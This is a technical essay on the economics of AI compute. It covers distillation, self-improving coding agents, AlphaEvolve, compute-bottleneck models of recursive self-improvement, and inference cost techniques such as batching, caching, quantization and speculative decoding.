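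A longer training run with a larger network reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The lower rating was about the level of the program that had beaten a European champion two years earlier. Training had distilled a great deal of search into the network, but searching during play still added more than 2,000 points.

Language models can use the same loop on tasks where a program can check the answers. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning for many questions, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and then tries again. RL on reasoning tasks is similar, since making many attempts is the amplification and adjusting the parameters is the distillation. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, most reasoning models learn to write longer chains of thought, so part of the gain requires extra compute at every use.

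The loop also needs something that makes the amplified answers better than the model's own. In Go, the rules provide this by determining who wins. When a model has to judge its own answers, repeated rounds can reinforce the answers it wrongly prefers.

### What small models lose

A small model trained on a large model's output doesn't acquire all of the large model's abilities. DeepSeek's report on R1 compares R1 with the smaller models trained on its answers. R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token.

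| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH-500, the easiest of the three benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model scored within five points of R1. On graduate science questions it scored 22 points below R1, and the smallest model scored not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The small models learned the style of working through a problem, but they have less room for facts, and 800,000 worked answers could not supply everything that a much larger model absorbed in pretraining.

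In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues found a case where this loss was harder to notice. They trained small models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters judged the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge and reasoning, the models improved little outside the kinds of task in their training examples. Ratings from casual users can therefore make a distilled model look closer to its teacher than it is, and the price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a correct answer on hard questions.

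### Agents that rewrite their own software

In 2025 and 2026, researchers built coding agents that improve themselves by editing their own harness, such as the tools for reading files and running code, while the model's weights stay fixed. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) begins with one simple agent. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from its archive, usually one that scores well and has few descendants. That agent analyzes the logs of its own failures, proposes a change and writes it into its code. The new agent then attempts coding tasks, 10 at first and up to 200 if it does well, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

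Over a run, the best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 31 per cent. Each SWE-bench run cost about $22,000. Two reduced versions, one without self-modification and one without the archive, cost about $10,000 per run and improved less.

The fixed cost of $22,000 pays off if the better agent costs less per solved task. If both agents cost $6 an attempt, raising the success rate from 20 to 50 per cent cuts the cost per solved task from $30 to $12, which recovers the fixed cost after about 1,200 solved tasks. Some of the changes the system discovered were forms of inference scaling, such as making several attempts at a task and having another model choose the best. If the new agent cost two and a half times as much per attempt, it would save nothing per solved task, although it would still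 solve tasks that the old one could not.

Testing accounts for most of the expense of self-improvement. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that a full run of its system costs about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot, and that the Darwin Gödel Machine costs about the same when it generates the same number of agents. One evaluation of 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $370 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

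Cheaper models and better use of each test have since reduced the cost. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents compare their failures across several tasks and learn from how other agents handled the same task. Each search used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, and 200 task evaluations.

| Test | Before | After | Time on eight H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.2% | 40 hours |
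| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 78.3% | 96 hours |

At $3 an hour per chip, the two searches would cost about $1,000 and $2,300. The SWE-bench gain was six tasks out of 60, and Liu and colleagues could afford few repeat runs. Tests that played no part in the search give stronger evidence. The agent evolved on Polyglot raised Qwen's score from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro in place of Qwen, the same agent solved 96.9 per cent of the full Polyglot set. Someone can therefore run the search on a cheap model and use the resulting agent with an expensive one.

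Gains are smaller when researchers score the result on separate tasks and repeat the whole search many times. Darzi, Balija and He (2026) did both in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, with twelve runs for each setting. They trained a simple predictor to estimate from the text of a proposed edit how much it would help, and their system tests only the most promising edits. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the score on unseen Polyglot tasks rose from 57.4 to 65.2 per cent after 9,280 task evaluations per run. An earlier method reached 64.0 per cent with the same number of evaluations, a difference well within the variation between runs. At the dollar per Polyglot task that *Group-Evolving Agents* reports for this model, a run would cost around $9,000, though Darzi, Balija and He's simpler harness probably uses fewer tokens.

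The procedure that proposes improvements is mostly fixed in these systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses instructions that people wrote for coding, which limits it in other fields. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a version that can also edit this procedure. But the weights stay the same, and an agent that keeps rewriting its harness is likely to run out of useful changes.

### Savings in Google's data centres

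AlphaEvolve improves software by having Google's Gemini models propose programs, scoring each one automatically, and building new proposals on the best. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that continuously recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Google has not published how much computing the search used, but at that rate, even a search that occupied all of Google's machines for a full day would recover the computing it used in 143 days.

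AlphaEvolve also sped up one matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which shortened training by 1 per cent. The routine therefore took about 5 per cent of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could have saved. Large gains from this kind of work need many separate improvements. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed several more, including a circuit in Google's next AI chip and a rule for managing cached data. The system found the rule in two days, a task that had previously taken people months.

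Anthropic calls such improvements "compute multipliers". In a video for investors that Willison transcribed, the company says that a fourfold multiplier lets it train the same model with 25 units of compute instead of 100, and that multipliers stack. It expects Claude to find new multipliers by itself in future.

### What AI companies spend on their own agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures on internal use. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates exceed $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. The cost to OpenAI is probably lower than the list price. According to Willison's description of a chart in the post, the median was about $150 a day in June, so it roughly quadrupled in two months.

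Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. OpenAI cautions that its supply of compute had also grown. People still choose the projects, and they had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a complete research project by agents on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Success was measured as the share closed of the gap between the weak model's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. People had chosen the problem and written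 the scoring, and the method did not carry over cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models. Such a result depends on a well-defined score, as AlphaEvolve's results do.

### Whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop

If agents can do AI research, better models could produce better agents, which could in turn produce better models. A developer could then improve its software faster and faster without buying more chips. Sceptics reply that testing ideas takes compute, so even a million extra researchers would help little if they all had to share the same machines.

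Economists express the disagreement with a formula for research output Y from compute K and labour L:

Y = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by one per cent. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and adding enough labour can make up for a fixed supply of compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed supply of compute limits output however much labour the company adds.

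The table shows how many times faster research would go with compute fixed, γ at 0.5 and more labour.

| σ | ρ | 100 times the labour | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 316 | no limit |

Epoch AI argued that a software-only acceleration would not last long, using an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing.

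Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, for AI companies. They collected wages, staff numbers, chip prices and estimated compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all, and looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to people. Their baseline estimate is 2.58, which makes compute and labour easy substitutes. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, the estimate fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

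The two estimates differ because chips became much cheaper over the decade while experiments at the frontier became more expensive. The data aren't good enough to show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they set it at a third of training compute throughout. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of frontier experiments never changed. The second estimate therefore depends almost entirely on changes in staff numbers, which include people who do no research.

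Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute need not bind until late in the process. He gives several reasons to distrust estimates from manufacturing:

- They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while the argument needs it to vary by many orders of magnitude.
- They measure the effect of more workers, and AI researchers would also become smarter and faster.
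- Over longer periods σ tends to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies reorganise production around whatever they have most of. Fast-thinking AI could reorganise in days or weeks.
- They imply that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress only 2 to 100 times. He finds anything below 10 implausible, given how much they could do by designing better experiments, running smaller ones and stopping bad ones early.

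Davidson's strongest point is that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. When better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, so experiments grow along with labour. This helps only if small experiments are informative about large models. He notes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. He thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. In the table, that range makes little difference with 100 times the labour but an enormous difference with 100,000 times. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

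The size of the experiments matters just as much if σ is exactly 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses growth rates of 1.3 for research compute, 0.85 for labour and 1.1 for software efficiency, and gives compute two thirds of the weight. The combined research input then grows at 1.15, so each doubling of it brings 0.96 doublings of efficiency. Progress speeds up by itself only if this figure exceeds 1. If better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, 0.96 applies, which is close enough to 1 that small errors in the growth rates could change the conclusion. If experiments must stay near frontier scale, only labour grows, the figure falls to 0.32, and the feedback loop dies out. The essay calls for direct tests, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.

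Events at OpenAI suggest that compute is already scarce. In August 2026 the company restricted experiments on its Astra models for security reasons, and the models' RL chip time fell by 59 per cent in a week. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, though this doesn't show how much more they would learn with extra chips.

Running agents also takes compute away from experiments. *Research acceleration* counts compute among the limits on progress and expects it to matter more as other limits are removed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiments, inference, training, labour and data as separate possible bottlenecks. If AI does all the labour, the two-thirds weight above implies that a company would do best to spend twice as much compute on experiments as on the agents that design them.

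Tasks that only people can do also limit self-improvement. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology both increases the research that AI does per unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that AI can't do. Because the tasks are complements, cheaper agents alone can speed up research only until the tasks left to people hold it back. The model covers only research labour and leaves out limits on experimental and training compute.

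### The time it takes to go round the loop

Most models of AI self-improvement treat progress as continuous. They commonly make the rate of improvement proportional to A^r, where A is the level of technology. If r is greater than 1, A becomes infinite in a finite time. Nobody expects that literally, but the growth curve suggests very sudden change. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that such change is harder to achieve than these models imply, because each generation of AI takes time to build the next.

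This is the generation time. If it has a minimum, only finitely many improvements fit into any period and each adds a finite amount, so A can't reach infinity by any date, however large the improvements are. A can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on add up to two years, but 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly, and their total grows without limit.

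In practice, self-improvement loops have different minimum times. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, better pretraining takes months, and a new harness can take seconds. Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements soon if the slow ones make no progress. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can shorten a pretraining run only by making the algorithms more efficient or accepting a smaller run. It would take 69 successive improvements the size of AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent to halve the training time.

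A floor on the generation time would still allow very fast growth. Suppose the first loop takes a year, each later loop takes half as long as the one before until it reaches a floor of one month, and capability doubles with every loop. The first four loops take 22.5 months, and after that capability grows 4,096-fold a year. Growth speeds up at first and then becomes exponential, until it approaches some limit on hardware, algorithms or data.

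The conclusion also depends on how capability is measured. Many of the models track efficiency, the amount of AI labour a given stock of chips can supply. Ord points out that even unlimited efficiency might not make an AI good at work whose quality no program can check. Rollouts, distillation and self-editing agents also depend on such checks. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times for pretraining and for RL. The reports from OpenAI and Anthropic cover agent spending, code and experiments, but not generation times.

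## Ways to make inference cheaper

The cost per token is the hourly cost of the hardware divided by the number of tokens it generates in that hour, so generating more tokens per hour on the same hardware makes each one cheaper. This applies to serving customers, generating RL rollouts and running research agents. A machine that costs $20 an hour and generates 10,000 tokens a second produces 36 million tokens an hour, at about $0.56 per million. If it stands idle half the time, the cost rises to $1.11 per million.

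A developer can lower the cost of inference before release by overtraining a small model, choosing a model with fewer layers, or distilling a large model into a smaller one. After release, the provider can switch to cheaper hardware, generate more tokens on the same hardware, or use fewer tokens per answer.

### Why output costs more than input

A server fetches the model's parameters from memory once to process a whole prompt, so arithmetic takes most of the time. To generate the answer, it has to fetch them again for every token, so the arithmetic units mostly wait for memory.

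Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) includes a worked example for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. The model runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, and each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. With 100 users, reading the prompts takes about 100 milliseconds of arithmetic and 1 millisecond of memory traffic. Generating the answers takes 50 milliseconds of arithmetic and 918 milliseconds of memory traffic, because the chips have to read 500 gigabytes of parameters 1,000 times.

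With chunked prefill, serving software can use the idle arithmetic units to read the next prompts in small pieces while the chips generate answers. A round of answers then takes roughly the larger of the total arithmetic time (1.5 milliseconds per user) and the total memory time (869 milliseconds plus 0.5 milliseconds per user). The table uses this formula.

| Users at once | Time per round | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user | Cost per token, relative to the lowest |
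|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 | 6.1× |
| 400 | 1.07 s | 374,000 | 935 | 1.8× |
| 870 | 1.31 s | 667,000 | 766 | 1× |
| 1,740 | 2.61 s | 667,000 | 383 | 1× |

Increasing the batch size beyond about 870 users no longer lowers the cost. With 25,000-token prompts, the limit is about 130 users. Real machines are slower than the speeds in the table. After comparing the formula with 111 benchmark runs, Epoch AI estimated that chips reach 65 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their peak memory speed, and lose another 5 milliseconds per token to fixed delays. Those delays alone limit each user to 200 tokens a second.

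A provider can also speed up a model by spreading it over more chips. Each chip then has less to read and calculate, but the chips have to combine their results after nearly every matrix multiplication, which takes longer with more chips. In Erdil's model, Llama 3 70B with 8-bit parameters reaches its top speed of 189 tokens a second on 24 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, serving a single user this way costs about $70 per million tokens. Serving 136 users on seven chips, at 107 tokens a second per user, costs $0.27 per million.

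Actual prices suggest that customers value speed highly. Erdil's model matched them only when he assumed that the value of a token rises with roughly the cube of the speed, so a customer would pay about eight times as much for tokens that arrive twice as fast. Measured savings from batching are smaller than the ideal. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests by Zhuang and colleagues in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost 2.6-fold.

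### Storing past computation

Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, using two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in every layer. These lists don't change as the text grows, so servers keep them in memory, in the KV cache. Without it, the network would have to process about 1.1 million tokens instead of 2,500 to write a 500-token answer to a 2,000-token prompt.

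A server can also keep the cache after finishing an answer and reuse it when another request starts with the same text. This matters most for agents, which resend their whole history at every step. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed recorded coding sessions on several kinds of server for the research firm SemiAnalysis. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. A server with Nvidia's B300 chips, handling 384 sessions at once, reused cached results for 91 per cent of the input from the chips' own memory and another 1.4 per cent from the server's ordinary memory. It had to compute less than 8 per cent of the input, which cut the computation for input thirteenfold.

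The cache takes up a lot of memory. Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes per token, so a conversation of 128,000 tokens fills 42 gigabytes, over half the memory of an H100. The B200 has a third less memory than the B300, and even with about half as many sessions, it found only 73 per cent of the input in the chips' own memory and fetched nearly 20 per cent from ordinary memory, which is slower. To reuse the cache, a request also has to go to the chips that hold its history. In one test of the MiniMax M3 model, each group of chips kept its own part of the cache, and the server found only 29 per cent of the input there, out of a possible 96 per cent.

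The chips must also read the cache for every new token, and users can't share it as they share the parameters. Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, stores about 360 kilobytes per token. Erdil calculated that with a 100,000-token text, each output token requires reading 36 gigabytes of cache, which alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens on H100s, however many users share the machine. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version of about 60 kilobytes per token, which makes it roughly six times cheaper to serve at this length. But its attention needs about four times as much arithmetic, so on long texts arithmetic tends to limit its chips more than reading memory does.

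### Lower-precision numbers

Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory traffic for parameters, and an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil estimated costs of $0.70 per million tokens at 16 bits, $0.37 at 8 bits and $0.23 at 4 bits, with speeds of 83, 99 and 122 tokens a second respectively.

Tumkur, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Inference Engineering Pareto Atlas*, measured the effect on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model running on Nvidia L4, A100 and H100 chips. They scored accuracy on 200 school maths questions, once requiring an exact answer format and once accepting any format.

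| Version | Time per output token | Accuracy, exact format | Accuracy, any format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1× | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| 8-bit parameters | 0.61–0.65× | 76.0% | 80.5% |
| 4-bit parameters | 0.34–0.53× | 72.0% | 81.0% |
| 8-bit KV cache, not calibrated | not reduced | 0% | 0% |

Storing the parameters in 8 bits cut inference time by more than a third and barely affected accuracy. The 4-bit version was faster still, especially on the cheap L4 GPU, whose memory is slow. It lost points only because it broke the answer format more often, and with 200 questions the margin of error is about three points. Converting the KV cache to 8 bits without first rescaling its values ruined every answer. The server still generated tokens at its normal rate, so a speed test would not have detected the fault. Better methods of compressing the cache may avoid this.

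One test on one small model can't show that lower precision is safe in general. Heavily overtrained models lose more quality when compressed, and 200 school maths questions are a poor test of long chains of reasoning, where small errors can accumulate.

### Mixture-of-experts models and sparse attention

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so Kimi K2.6 does about a thirtieth of the arithmetic of an ordinary trillion-parameter model. The saving in memory traffic is much smaller when many users are served together, because their tokens need different experts. If each token uses one expert in 56, as in Kimi K3, and the choices are independent, a batch of one token reads 2 per cent of the experts, a batch of 56 reads 64 per cent and a batch of 200 reads 97 per cent. A large provider therefore reads nearly the whole model for each batch and needs many users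 to share each read.

Erdil estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, costs $1.10 per million tokens at 116 tokens a second, while the dense Llama 3.1 405B costs $1.31 at 61. But large mixture-of-experts models need a lot of hardware to start. Kimi K3 doesn't fit on a server with eight B200 chips, so anyone who runs it for a few users has to pay for far more memory than those users can keep in use.

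Sparse attention lets each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. The possible saving grows with the length of the text. In the earlier example of a million-token text, where full attention takes 16 times as much arithmetic as everything else, limiting each token to 64,000 earlier ones would cut the total arithmetic about eightfold. It would also reduce the amount of data read from the cache. However, the selection may leave out a detail the answer depends on.

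Few measurements exist of how much sparse attention saves. Tumkur and colleagues had to simulate it because their serving software, vLLM, did not implement it, so their cheapest configurations depend partly on an assumed saving. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, uses a related idea. Some of its layers replace ordinary attention with a form that, in theory, keeps a summary of constant size instead of a cache that grows with the text.

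### Separate chips for reading and writing

Long prompts can hold up other users' answers when the same chips read prompts and generate answers. Many providers therefore use a separate group of chips for each job and can tune each group accordingly. According to *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026), this has become the industry standard, and both DeepSeek and Google's Gemini use it. The drawback is that the prompt-reading chips must send each request's KV cache to the other group over the network, about 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token prompt to Kimi K2.6.

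Two 2024 systems established the method of processing prompts and generating text on separate groups of chips. Splitwise handled 1.4 times as many requests at 20 per cent lower cost, and DistServe handled up to 7.4 times as many within fixed limits on delay. But *From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (2026) attributes such gains to the whole set-up, including the number of chips in each group and the way the system routes requests. According to the vLLM documentation, separation does not in itself increase throughput, and its direct benefit is more consistent delays.

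Tests by Quilici and colleagues in 2026 support this. Nvidia's most competitive set-ups for DeepSeek V4 Pro all separated the two phases. On AMD's MI355X chips, separation helped only slightly when the servers were heavily loaded, slowed them when they were tuned for quick replies, and greatly lengthened the wait for the first token.

The split also creates idle capacity. A prompt can use only the chips in its own group, so queues get longer, according to *Tropical* (2026), and the generating chips may sit idle waiting for prompts. *Crossflow* (2026) notes that providers also have to keep spare chips in both groups because demand for reading prompts and writing answers varies. Chunked prefill avoids both problems but lets prompts interfere somewhat with answers. In the Kimi K2.6 example, it lets 870 users finish a round in 1.3 seconds instead of 2.2.

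Separating prompt reading from answer writing also allows a cheaper model to do the reading. In *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026), a slimmed-down version of a 75-billion-parameter model reads the prompt and passes its cache to the full model, which writes the answer. This made reading only 5 to 7 per cent faster and slightly reduced quality.

### Chips built for inference

A chip's memory bandwidth and its links to other chips matter more for generating text than its peak FLOPs. Nvidia's H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second from its main memory and the newer B200 reads 8, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. The chip designer Groq puts the memory on the processor itself and reaches 150 terabytes a second. An earlier Groq chip reached 80, about 24 times as much as an H100, but Erdil found that it served models only two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia-based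 hosts. That Groq chip also held 230 megabytes, so a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits would need about 300 of them.

*RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026) proposes a chip specifically for reasoning models, whose long outputs leave ordinary chips waiting for memory most of the time. The design comes from a university group, and no provider yet uses it to serve customers.

New general-purpose chips have made inference much cheaper. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 with 4-bit numbers gave 12 times the performance per dollar of the H100 for Qwen3.5, though some of that gain comes from the lower precision. In the MLPerf Inference v6.1 benchmark, Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips were 95 per cent faster than the GB300, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). It also reports that software changes alone had made Nvidia's existing systems up to 1.6 times faster since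 the previous version of the benchmark.

Cheaper chips can lower the cost of inference without being faster. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (2026) compares a server with ordinary graphics chips against one that pools many inexpensive accelerators. The pooled server generated more tokens per dollar, mainly because it cost less to buy. This advantage shrank only slightly under the assumption that its chips drew three times as much power.

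### Speculative decoding

When memory is the bottleneck, a large model can check several tokens in about the time it takes to generate one. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this by having a small draft model propose the next few tokens, which the large model then processes in a single pass, as it would a prompt. This pass gives the large model's probabilities for every possible token at each position.

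*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) gave a rule for accepting or rejecting a token proposed by the draft model, based on the large model's probability for that token, p, and the draft model's, q.

- If p is at least as large as q, keep the proposed token.
- If p is smaller, keep it with probability p/q.
- At the first rejection, discard the remaining proposals and draw a replacement in proportion to p − q, counting only tokens for which p is larger than q.
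- If the large model rejects nothing, draw one more token from its own probabilities.

Every pass therefore yields at least one token, even if the draft was useless.

The rule leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. Suppose only two tokens are possible, A and B. The large model gives them probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and the draft model gives them 80 and 20 per cent. The draft model proposes A 80 per cent of the time, and the system keeps it with probability 0.6/0.8, so A comes out 60 per cent of the time. The draft model proposes B 20 per cent of the time, and the system always keeps it. In the remaining 20 per cent of cases, the system rejects A and replaces it with B, the only token to which the large model gives a higher probability than the draft model does. B therefore comes out 40 per cent of the time.

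In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes tokens, and the system accepts or replaces them using the large model's probabilities. If the draft model gives a token probability q and the large model gives it probability p, the system outputs that token from an accepted proposal with probability min(p, q), the smaller of the two. When p is larger, replacements for rejected proposals add the missing p − q, so the total is always p. A bad draft model therefore makes the system slower but doesn't change the probabilities of its outputs.

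In practice, outputs vary a little. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Speculative Decoding* that turning speculation on or off changed the length of answers, even when the software always chose the most likely token. Answers also differed between batch sizes without speculation, because chips round numbers differently depending on the order of the arithmetic.

### How much speculation saves

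Suppose that the large model accepts each proposed token with probability a, independently of the others, and the draft model proposes g tokens at a time. The pass always gives one token. It gives a second if the first proposal passes, with probability a, a third if the first two pass, with probability a², and so on. The expected number of tokens per check is

1 + a + a² + … + a^g = (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a)

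With a = 0.8 and g = 4, that is 3.4 tokens per check. Drafting also takes time. If one step of the draft model takes a fraction c of the time of one large-model step, the speed-up is the number of tokens per check divided by 1 + gc. The table uses g = 4.

| Acceptance rate | Tokens per check | Speed-up, c = 0.05 | Speed-up, c = 0.125 | Speed-up, c = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 2.1 | 1.7× | 1.4× | 0.8× |
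| 0.7 | 2.8 | 2.3× | 1.8× | 1.1× |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 2.8× | 2.2× | 1.3× |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 3.4× | 2.7× | 1.6× |

Liu and colleagues measured c at about 0.125 when a 1-billion-parameter model drafted for Llama 3 70B, and estimated 0.375 when a 0.6-billion-parameter model drafted for an 8-billion-parameter one. Small models therefore gain less, because no model is small enough to draft for them at negligible cost.

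Acceptance rates in speculative decoding vary widely. Erdil estimated 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports an average of 0.54 for a 1-billion-parameter model drafting for a 7-billion-parameter one, with chat at 0.57 and maths at 0.52. On consumer hardware, *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) reports a best speed-up of 1.61 times, but three plausible set-ups ran slower than they did without speculation. In one of them, the software overhead of a single draft step took longer than a full step of the model it was meant to speed up.

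The technique also uses more arithmetic, because the large model processes tokens that it then rejects. At a = 0.8 and g = 4 it processes five positions to produce 3.4 tokens, about 1.5 times the usual amount. The extra arithmetic slows a server only when it has no idle arithmetic units. In the Kimi K2.6 formula, speculation at these settings makes a rack with 100 users 3.4 times as fast and a rack with 870 users 16 per cent slower, even if drafting takes no time. However, speculation lets the rack reach 86 per cent of its top throughput with about 160 users instead of 870, so each user gets answers much faster at nearly the lowest cost.

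Measured speed-ups show the same decline as the number of requests grows. Liu and colleagues tested several versions of speculation in vLLM on H100s. With EAGLE, which adds a small trained layer to the large model instead of using a separate draft model, the speed-up on school maths problems fell from 1.73 times with one request to 1.21 times with 128. Proposing a branching tree of 21 tokens gave a slightly larger speed-up with one request, but with 64 it was slower than no speculation. In *SpecPilot* (2026), the speed-up from a newer drafting method fell from 3.4 times with one request to 1.89 times with 24.

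Speculative decoding speeds up reasoning models about as much as others. On competition maths and graduate science questions, EAGLE-3 made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model 1.64 to 1.80 times as fast. Copying phrases from earlier in the text made it 1.50 to 1.58 times as fast, because long reasoning repeats variables and equations. Copying also works well for editing code, where most of the output already appears in the input. It gave no useful speedup in tests by Tumkur and colleagues, where answers were only 128 tokens long.

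*Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) extends speculative decoding by preparing the next proposals while the large model is still checking the previous ones. It averaged almost five times the speed of ordinary generation and was 30 per cent faster than the best existing speculative systems. The gains were largest at small batch sizes.

Speculative decoding improves speed more than it lowers cost. Erdil calculated that it speeds up Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens a second but raises the cost per million tokens from $6.54 to $7.33. Those settings best suit customers who pay for speed. A provider could instead keep the old speed and use the gain to lower the price.

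### Spending fewer tokens

Generating fewer tokens per answer, which none of the techniques above do, saves money on any hardware, and for long answers the cost falls by a larger proportion than the token count. The server rereads the KV cache for each new token, so when a long chain of reasoning follows a short prompt, the total amount of data read from the cache grows with the square of the chain's length. Cutting the chain from 20,000 tokens to 10,000 halves the arithmetic for the parameters but cuts cache reads to a quarter. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) frames the choice as minimising total cost while keeping answer quality above a fixed floor.

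Developers can train a model to reason more briefly by subtracting a small penalty for length from the reward in RL. If the reward for a correct answer is 1 and the penalty is 0.1 per 10,000 tokens, another 10,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than ten percentage points. The potential savings are probably large, since reasoning models with nearly the same score on competition maths can differ fivefold in the tokens they use. But the same penalty applies to easy and hard problems. If it is too large, the model learns to skip checks that would have caught its mistakes, and accuracy will fall most on the problems that most need long reasoning.

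Stopping early saves tokens without retraining. If an exact check is available, such as a proof checker, the system can make attempts one at a time and stop at the first success. If each attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time, a system limited to ten attempts makes 3.2 on average and is as likely to succeed as one that runs all ten at once. The user waits longer because the attempts don't run in parallel.

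A majority vote can also stop early. In the earlier example, 60 per cent of attempts are right and a vote among 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time. A system that stops as soon as one answer is ten votes ahead is just as accurate and uses 48 attempts on average. On an easier question, where 90 per cent of attempts are right, it needs only about 12. Stopping at a lead of three would take an average of eight attempts on the harder question, but the answer would be right only 77 per cent of the time.

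It is hard to know when to stop a single chain of reasoning. Models use more tokens on questions they get wrong, so a token cap saves the most tokens on answers that would have failed anyway. But it also cuts off some answers that would have succeeded, and the provider can't tell in advance which ones.

Compute budgets can depend on the difficulty of the question. A single budget would waste compute on medical questions, where McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain from extra tokens, and give too little to research-level maths. Snell and colleagues saved up to three quarters of the compute by adapting the method and the budget to each question, not counting the compute used to judge difficulty.

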